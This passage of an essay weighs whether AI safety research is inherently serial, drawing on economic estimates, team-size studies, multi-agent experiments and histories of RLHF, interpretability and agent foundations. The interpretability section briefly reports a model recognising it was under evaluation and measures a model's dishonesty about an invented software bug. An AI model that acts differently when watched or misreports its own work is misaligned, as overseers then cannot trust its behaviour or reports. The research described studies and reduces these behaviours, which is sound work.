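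The study does not measure how long any discovery has to take. As a rough illustration, suppose outsiders would need ten years to reach some result while the leading scientist is alive, and that their speed is proportional to the number of papers they write. If they wrote 8.6 percent more papers after the scientist's death, they would need 9.2 years, and if they wrote 38 percent more, 7.2 years. The delay is then between ten months and three years, much less than a generation, and a funder might be able to remove some of it by paying outsiders to enter the field sooner. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. Theoretical alignment research is such a field.

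### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010), and include the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

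In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) explains multiple discoveries by saying that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. If he is right, research is partly serial because discoveries have to wait for their prerequisites, but progress does not depend on any one person because several people then make the same discovery. Merton thought that even a genius's discoveries would eventually have been made by a considerable number of less talented scientists between them. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made by only one person are the ones that need explaining.

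Even when a discovery does not depend on any one person, it can take decades for someone else to make it. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people had to make them again. One was a form of Ohm's law, which he found in 1781 and Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827.

A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out everybody who tried and failed. Merton admitted that nobody knew how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem for it to be solved within a given time. He therefore argued against funders who wanted to avoid duplicated research, because if they paid only one group to work on each problem, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

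Even in a field with many simultaneous discoveries, more researchers could shorten the wait at each step of a chain. Suppose a hundred problems are ready to be solved, and each gets an average of one independent solution over ten years. If the solutions fall at random, about 37 problems get none, 37 get one, and 26 get two or more. Twice as many researchers would leave about 14 unsolved, and four times as many would leave about two. Once researchers are solving nearly every problem soon after it becomes ready, adding more can do little until new problems become ready.

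### Failures and early money

The four projects are famous because they succeeded, so choosing cases by fame leaves out the efforts that failed. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years and billions of dollars later, no regulator has licensed one. Someone who knew only about COVID-19 vaccines would conclude that a determined effort can produce a vaccine in a year.

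Long, well-funded failures are better evidence than slow successes that some work has a long minimum duration, because a lack of people or money is less likely to explain the delay. They still cannot prove it, because HIV researchers, for example, may be missing an idea that somebody could have had in 1990.

Fields also rarely receive very large resources while their basic concepts are still missing, which is the situation that matters most for the strong serial view. General relativity and algebraic geometry never had much money at that stage, and the Manhattan Project received its money after its basic concepts were in place. Cancer research in the United States comes closer. After the National Cancer Act of 1971, the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years, although scientists did not yet understand how genes cause cancer. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976.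 There was no cure by then, but that year Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene carried by a virus had come from a normal gene in healthy cells, which changed how researchers thought about the disease. The extra money may have brought a discovery like this one forward, but nobody can say by how many years, because there was no similar field without the money to compare it with.

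## What studies of research teams measure

The history of large projects suggests that extra people help more at some stages than at others, but it doesn't show how much they help. Economists have tried to estimate this from national statistics and patents. Other researchers have compared teams of different sizes, or given the same problem to different numbers of AI agents. Most of this work bears on λ, the exponent that relates the pace of research to the number of people working at once. Much less of it bears on the minimum duration D.

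### The idea-production equation

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it is rising, so the left side is technology's growth rate. I is the amount of research, for example the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and λ (lambda) how much a larger effort speeds up progress at any given moment.

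For a whole economy, A is usually total factor productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues used this measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing American spending on intellectual property by the earnings of educated workers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and the estimated number of researchers by 5.15 percent. They assumed that λ was 1 and estimated β at about 3.1. On that estimate, once productivity has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers.

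They had to assume a value for λ because it cannot be estimated from steady growth. The growth rate stays constant when I^λ rises at the same rate as A^β, and whether it does depends only on the ratio of β to λ. Each row of this table therefore fits the same record of steady growth equally well.

| λ | β | Researchers needed for the same growth once productivity has doubled | Effect of suddenly having ten times as many researchers |
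|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 8.6 times as many | Progress is 10 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 8.6 times as many | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 8.6 times as many | 1.3 times as fast |

A funder wondering what a thousand recruits would achieve needs the last column, which the record leaves open.

Fluctuations in real data could in principle separate the two exponents, but those in the American data are too small. Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI calculated a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research input, so about 67 yearly observations are only as useful as about three for telling λ and β apart. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which makes any value from slightly below zero to almost 3 compatible with the data. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

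### Estimates for particular fields

Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for several kinds of software. In the table, the ranges for the American economy and for Stockfish, a chess program, extend two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The other ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Field | Measure of research input | λ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Spending divided by earnings | 1.33 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
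| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes per day | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |

The last four estimates each rest on one average rate of progress over a period of four to 21 years, so they depend heavily on what Erdil and colleagues assumed beforehand. They started with a range for λ of 0.08 to 12.7, and the data narrowed it only somewhat.

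The Stockfish estimate is much better because the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving. A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent. But the input is computer testing, not people. Causation may also run the other way, since developers may run more tests when they have promising changes to try. In 2020 the program improved suddenly when developers began using a small neural network to judge positions.

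*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates of how strongly new ideas respond to research effort in an appendix. They range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. Many come from patent counts, which also change when patent law changes. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Sequeira and Neves that combined many such estimates and also found fairly strong diminishing returns. So λ is probably below 1 in many fields, though the evidence is too weak to choose between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. If the median deadline is five years and waiting gives no clearer view of the problem, nearly all of that range is below the threshold given earlier for spending early.

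### Time spent learning

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. He found that the age at first patent among American inventors was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that Nobel prizewinners and famous inventors started making important contributions at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

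In a field like that, a sudden increase in funding adds few contributors until students finish their training. An economist who compares spending with results over a short period will therefore find a low λ, even if those students later prove very useful.

The burden of knowledge is probably lighter in AI safety, a young field with less to learn. It also adds little delay to the slow route Soares describes, in which each generation replaces its teachers' concepts and most of the wait is for a new generation. At the rate Jones found for inventors, researchers who started thirty years from now would be less than two years older when they began than today's beginners are.

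### Small teams and large ones

Soares also thinks that new concepts often come from one person rethinking a subject alone. The best-known statistical support for a similar claim is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

They measured how far later work replaced a paper's sources with the paper itself. Let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is then

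D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

(This D is unrelated to minimum duration.) If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to older work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, the average disruption score fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Differences in subject matter explained little of the decline, most of which appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

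Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later argued that the score depends too much on the length of reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely later authors are to cite at least one of them, which lowers the score whatever the paper contains. After allowing for this, they found that the relation between team size and the score was very small, and that above about eight authors, larger teams scored slightly higher. Other critics pointed out that when a database lacks a paper's references, j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1.

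Even if Wu and his colleagues were right about small teams, their result would not show that new ideas need many calendar years. A funder with fifty researchers could set up ten teams of five working at the same time. The result would bear more on how to organise extra people than on whether they can save time.

### Why open-source studies disagree

Open-source software projects record every change, so researchers can compare output with team size across thousands of them. Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giacomo Ghezzi reported in 2014 that output rose with roughly the 4/3 power of the number of active contributors, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers and found instead that each developer produced less as teams grew. Maillart and Sornette defended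 the first result in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). The title refers to the saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, and to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people in larger groups each tend to achieve less.

Sornette's group counted the changes that developers submitted, and included only people active in the same few days. Scholtes's group measured how much text each change altered, and counted everyone who had contributed within about ten months as part of the team.

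These choices can produce opposite answers for the same project. Suppose that two people submit two changes each in a quiet week, and ten people submit six each in the week before a release. Five times as many people then produce fifteen times as much, an exponent of about 1.7, but the approaching release caused both increases. Over a whole year, the same project might have five regular developers who submit 40 changes each and 45 occasional helpers who submit one each. Compared with a project that has only the five regulars, this team is ten times as large and produces 22 percent more, an exponent of about 0.09. The exponent is low because the helpers did very little, not because people got in each other's way.

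*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study, in which Murić and colleagues examined projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output rose faster than team size, but the effect weakened in teams of more than ten. Productivity was highest where a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from everyone else. That arrangement would be hard to extend to a thousand full-time researchers.

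The funder's question can't be answered with these exponents, because nobody assigned people to projects at random. Popular projects attract more contributors, and difficult projects may need more.

### Different numbers of agents, same problem, same hours

Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by using AI agents. They can give the same problem to one, ten or a hundred agents for the same number of hours, as Trammell proposed. Several groups ran experiments roughly like this in 2026.

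*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and ranked their results against those of the human competitors. Every agent had its own processor, so computing power rose with the number of agents. After 24 hours, one agent had beaten 57 percent of the competitors on average, four had beaten 71 percent and eight 72 percent. After 72 hours, eight agents did no better than four.

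Eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9 and one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8, a difference within the margin of error. Extra agents could therefore replace time almost completely in the early part of this task, but only when they could build on each other's solutions. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues made eight agents start from scratch at every attempt, the group reached only 65 after 72 hours, close to the 63.5 of a single agent that could improve on its earlier attempts. Eight agents that shared their solutions reached 76. Later steps in this task needed earlier ones, although each step took hours rather than years.

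Larger groups still help on some tasks. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft gave agents six hours to rebuild five complicated programs without seeing the original code. A single agent's programs passed 19 percent of the tests, and those built by groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 21, 27 and 29 percent. On one program, the document converter pandoc, 128 agents reached 51 percent and 1,024 agents reached 55 percent.

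Zhan and colleagues also recorded how quickly different groups reached the same standard, which is closer to the definition of λ. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests when checked after half an hour, while eight agents had done so by the check at an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. Because the checks were half an hour apart, any value above 0.25 would fit. The estimate also comes from a single task, and the agents knew they were copying a program that already worked.

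λ depends on how well the agents work together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to act as a small company, with one chief and up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, these companies matched the average score of a single agent that produced as much text, in about a third of the estimated time. If all nine members were working, that is a λ of 0.5. But when Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training into the same arrangement, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

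### What the extra agents did

Agents duplicate each other's work even when they are trying not to. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents extending a program that reads structured documents. They independently wrote nearly identical code for the same feature. One then posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other had last checked the notes before that one was posted, and built the feature too. Within 13 minutes they had built two features twice, and the second versions added nothing to the score.

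Sharing more information can make the copying worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and faster code for graphics chips. Teammates could post to a shared forum. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team, but in a large one everybody ends up working on the same idea. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. There were only one to five runs of each size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only new or unread posts, so better tools might change the result.

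Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100 on all four of those tasks. They also did better than 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks, and 27 percent better on average across all 12. Wu and his colleagues' advice about small teams may therefore hold for AI agents even if their measure of disruption is unsound.

More agents may not bring more ideas if they all think alike. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), a controlling AI assigned agents to problems from a university mathematics competition. Two of the hardest problems received more than 80 agents each, and many of these worked on the same central difficulty without a fundamentally new approach. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in a narrow range, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. The benefit of adding agents also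 varies between tasks. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents did better than one on three of four problems. The exception was improving the training of a small language model, which is close to the task Trammell suggested for measuring how far AI research can be divided.

### λ and the longest chain

A low λ is not by itself evidence of serial dependence, because even completely independent attempts by agents have diminishing returns, as Wang and colleagues explain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in agents therefore adds less than the one before.

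A high λ is not evidence against serial dependence either. Suppose every invention takes one person 25 years and nobody can speed it up. If twice as many inventors start work each year, the number of inventions per year will double 25 years later. An economist who allowed for the delay would find a λ of 1, but each invention would still take 25 years. National statistics add up thousands of projects at different stages, so they don't show how long each one takes.

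To measure D, an experimenter would have to fix a standard and keep adding agents until the time needed to reach it stopped falling. The pandoc experiment partly does this, and the time was still falling at 128 agents. The same method could give minimum durations for many kinds of engineering, but it requires a standard that everyone can recognise. Mathematicians have one even for very hard problems. For example, they had agreed in advance what they had to prove to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that made its final proof, but we can't infer from that figure how long a thousand agents would have needed.

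The other studies also depend on having something to count, whether productivity, citations, code changes or passed tests. Theorists still trying to say what it means for an AI to have a goal have nothing comparable to count, and none of these studies includes a field at that stage.

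## What AI safety's own record shows

None of those studies covers a field that is still looking for its basic concepts, but AI safety now has more than a decade of its own results. Step B depends on step A only if nobody could have done B without A. Later AI safety papers cite earlier ones and often come from the same people, but that isn't enough to show serial dependence. Even if A inspired B, someone might have been able to do B without it.

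One can apply the test by listing everything B needed and finding out when the last item became available. If B followed within months, people were probably waiting for that item, which might be an earlier safety result, a better AI model or more computing power. If everything had been available for years, either nobody had thought of B or hardly anybody was trying. Those two causes are hard to separate, since people seldom find an idea they aren't looking for. Hindsight also makes ideas look more obvious than they were, so the test probably misses some dependence.

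### Training from human preferences

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

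The basic method was older than the work of Christiano and colleagues, who followed papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with much simpler tasks and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues saw their contribution as making the method work in deep reinforcement learning, where a large neural network learns by trial and error. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes their contribution the same way. The learning algorithms they used dated from 2015 and 2016, so this step had to wait for capability research and then followed within a year or two. Lack of interest may also have delayed it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

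Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues next applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took the comparisons from the 2017 paper and, from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Both were available by mid-2017, but a good enough language model wasn't. OpenAI announced GPT-2 only seven months before their paper appeared. Florian Böhm and colleagues did much the same for summaries in 2019, which also suggests that researchers had lacked a model, not the idea.

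The 2019 models mostly summarised by copying whole sentences, perhaps because the hired raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used models up to nine times as large and supervised the raters closely. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The 2020 work depended on the 2019 work in a practical way, because the first attempt had shown what needed fixing.

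*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The field already had the idea and the model, since Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as "a direct application of RLHF" and GPT-3 had existed since May 2020. It lacked data, much of which extra raters could have supplied sooner. But some of the data had to be collected in sequence. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 instructions, so raters wrote the first ones to train early InstructGPT models. Customers' requests to those models then became training data for later ones.

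InstructGPT came 57 months after the 2017 paper. For 28 of those months, the language model used in the next step had not yet appeared (20 months waiting for GPT-2 and eight for GPT-3). The work itself took the other 29 months. More safety researchers could not have shortened the wait for capability research, which made up about half of the delay.

After 2022 the chain split into many branches. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) replaced comparisons with written comments and, with only 100 of them, produced summaries about as good as human ones. Only the largest models could use the comments, so this variant also needed a better model first. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), an AI instead of a person judges which answer better fits a given principle. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites several other variants from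 2024. Most of these variants depended on RLHF but not on each other, so separate teams could develop them at the same time. Automated researchers already do this kind of search well when there is a score to improve.

One variant was missing only an idea. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the predicted preference for answer y to question x, ρ is the original model, π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), and Ziegler and colleagues used that solution in 2019 to check their results. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford turned it around. They wrote r as β log(π/ρ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when people compare two answers. Developers could then train a model directly on the comparisons,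 without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Anyone who read the 2019 paper could have done this algebra, but nobody published it for almost four years.

Christiano attributes the slow progress of more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a question into parts to help a human judge, to the lack of a large enough model. He had expected these methods to become interesting with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most convincing argument that his early work had little impact, because people could have waited for larger models and done something else in the meantime.

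He also thinks that somebody else would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, if his group had not. A commenter disagreed, saying that outside OpenAI only Anthropic had built such a system before ChatGPT, and that many of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI. The commenter overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and announced in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But three of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind, so Sparrow is poor evidence of what would have happened without that paper.

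### From circuits to the Jacobian lens

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its answers. Several of its best-known results since 2020 did not depend on the one before, although the series looks sequential.

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that networks contain meaningful features, such as detectors for curves, and that the connections between features form circuits people can understand. The researchers also met an obstacle, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the article, already mentions "superposition neurons" for cars and dogs. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

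In September 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used very small networks to show when superposition occurs. They didn't need a better model or more computing power than people had in 2020, so the gap of two and a half years came from a shortage of ideas or people. Olah had meanwhile helped found Anthropic, where his team studied the circuits of language models before turning to superposition. In a larger field, somebody else might have taken up superposition during that time.

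A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the activity of a larger one using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In autumn 2023, two groups, led by Hoagy Cunningham and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, published results from applying sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already used the underlying mathematics, sparse coding, on natural images in 1996, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and two colleagues used it on the internal states of a language model. Sparse autoencoders therefore did not depend on Elhage's 2022 work on superposition. That work still seems to have mattered, because it gave researchers a reason to expect the method to work. Few people followed up the 2021 paper, but several groups took up the method within about a year of Elhage's results.

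The next two steps pass the test more clearly. Bricken's group had studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. This took computing power, engineering and experience from the smaller study. In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. They could not have drawn these diagrams without a way to find the features. Researchers had been trying to draw circuits between single neurons since 2020, but superposition made the results hard to read.

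In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer of a model, they calculate how a small change in the internal state would affect the words the model produces then or later, and average the effect over a thousand texts. The lens then turns any internal state into a short list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to the thoughts a person can put into words. In one test, the lens listed the words "fake" and "fictional", which showed that the model had recognised it was being evaluated.

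This step did not depend on circuit tracing or sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues trace the lens to the logit lens (2020), which reads a model's internal states as words, to the tuned lens (2023), which corrects for differences between layers, and to a 2023 paper by Evan Hernandez and colleagues that averaged the same kind of calculation over a handful of examples. They define their results in terms of sparse features, but calculating the lens doesn't require an autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, much of the interpretation came from a model of the human brain that neuroscientists had described in 2001.

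Every ingredient was available by 2023, so the remaining three-year delay seems to be because no one had thought of the idea. The work may also have been waiting partly for larger models, since Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether smaller models have the same structure. A model must also be fairly capable before it has hidden strategies worth finding.

The same paper shows how hard it can be to separate dependence from inspiration. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with words it might say, then training it to express good principles when asked to reflect should also improve its behaviour when it isn't asked. On a test of whether a model admits to having invented a software bug, this training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. The training uses only text, so anyone could have done it without the lens. But the researchers got the idea from the lens and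 needed it to confirm their explanation. When they removed the internal directions for words about ethics, the score rose back to 0.22.

The results from *Zoom In* to the Jacobian lens span more than six years. The longest stretch in which each step clearly depended on the one before lasted about a year and a half, from autumn 2023 to March 2025.

### Logical induction and embedded agency

Theoretical alignment research is closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at MIRI, published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. They treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market. A reasoner meets their standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm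 and proved that it meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use.

In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, about the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, can change itself, and has parts that may work against each other. The essay discusses logical induction but did not depend on it, since MIRI had listed many of the same problems in its 2014 research agenda. Garrabrant's 2021 work on finite factored sets, a mathematical treatment of cause and time, did not need logical induction either. A 2023 theory of rational choice by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer depends on it more clearly, because it adapts the betting standard to decisions. The theory came seven years after logical induction, although it needed no new AI model and hardly any computing power.

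In 2016 MIRI had roughly ten researchers, and few people elsewhere worked on these questions full-time. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. With so few people, one would expect slow progress even if the work were easy to divide. Ten people would take 25 years to finish a theory that needs 250 person-years of parallel work, and just as long to finish one that needs 25 years of steps done in sequence. Fifty people would finish the parallel work in five years but still need 25 for the sequential work, and there have never been fifty people working on it. The theory may also be aimed at the wrong questions, in which case neither more people nor more time would help.

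Simultaneous discoveries offer a little evidence about which explanation is right. If a serial field has plenty of people, several of them should reach each new step at about the same time, as two groups did with sparse autoencoders. But no other group seems to have been close to logical induction in 2016. This suggests that theoretical alignment has too few people, but it could also have too little time, if the work is a long chain of steps that more people would speed up only slightly.

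### The comparison with capability research

Faster AI progress harms safety in the way Yudkowsky claimed only if safety work is more serial than capability research. We can also apply the test to some of the main advances in capability research.

| Step | The last thing it needed | Delay after that | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014), which lets a network choose which input words to use for each word it produces | Neural networks for translation (2013–14) | About a year or less | Idea |
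| Transformer (2017), which relies on attention instead of reading words in order | Attention | Under three years | Idea |
| GPT-3 (2020), a transformer with 175 billion parameters | Enough chips and money | Probably short | Computing power |
| o1 (2024), which OpenAI trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers | A model that already solved some hard problems (about 2022–23) | One to two years | Idea and engineering |

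Each of these steps used the one above it, so they form a chain of three links over ten years. Preference training also took ten years, from Akrour's 2012 paper to InstructGPT, and has four links when counted the same way. But the number of links depends on how finely one divides the work, so a difference of one isn't evidence that practical safety research is more serial than capability research.

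The capability chain wasn't entirely necessary either. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that networks improve predictably with more data, and most of the networks they tested used designs older than the transformer. So people could have discovered the benefits of scale without the transformer. It mattered because older language networks had to process a text one word at a time during training, while a transformer can process all the words at once, which lets many chips share the work. This removed the kind of serial bottleneck that Amdahl said designers kept finding ways around.

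This comparison leaves out the part of safety research that the strong serial view is about. Nobody can count the steps to a theory of goals because it is unfinished, whereas people know about attention and transformers because they succeeded. The record therefore supports Yudkowsky's asymmetry only if the missing theory is necessary.

Faster capability research can harm practical safety work, even when much of the time that work takes is spent waiting for models. Suppose AI had advanced twice as fast after June 2017, while the 29 months of work on preference training took as long as before. The 28 months of waiting would have shrunk to 14, so InstructGPT would have been ready after 43 months instead of 57. But by then AI would have reached the level it actually reached after 86 months, in August 2024, which is more than two years of progress beyond where it was when InstructGPT was actually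 ready.

Safety research can also speed up AI. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it closer by one to four weeks, while the commenter who disagreed with him about RLHF put ChatGPT's effect at eight to sixteen weeks. Under the chances assumed in the section on starting now, a seven-year chain of research becomes about 6 percentage points less likely to finish in time for each year that AI arrives earlier. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT would lower that chance by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the commenter's by 0.9 to 1.8. Whether RLHF was worth such a loss depends on how much it helped, but neither estimate is near the two years in Soares's toy model.

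### Growth without a comparison group

The field has grown a great deal since most of this work began. A count published on an AI safety forum in 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the number of technical researchers since 2010 rises by 21 percent a year.

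These figures are rough. The person who made the count estimated them from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and counted one organisation twice. The curve also assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it started, which overstates the early numbers and understates growth. But the same person had often found people who had been working for years without being counted, from which one reader inferred that the 2025 total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. Another reader guessed that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI, even as their number rises.

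Safety researchers have published far more since 2022, especially on interpretability, but it is unclear how much of the progress the extra people caused. The models they study also became much more capable in those years, computing power became cheaper, and the ideas about superposition had already appeared. No similar field had the same models and ideas but did not grow, so there is no comparison that would separate these causes. Theoretical alignment grew less, but it differs from interpretability in almost every other way, so it can't serve as the comparison.

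AI safety lost one of its largest sources of money within days when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The effect on research is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which brought in new people, money and things to study. Otherwise, researchers could in principle have compared the projects that lost grants with similar ones that did not.

A funder could test whether adding researchers speeds progress by listing twenty open problems of similar difficulty, doubling the number of people working on ten chosen at random, and seeing whether those ten advance faster than the rest. For problems like those in interpretability, she might learn something within two or three years. For theory, she would first have to find enough qualified people, and if Soares is right about how long new concepts take to develop, she might wait decades for the result.
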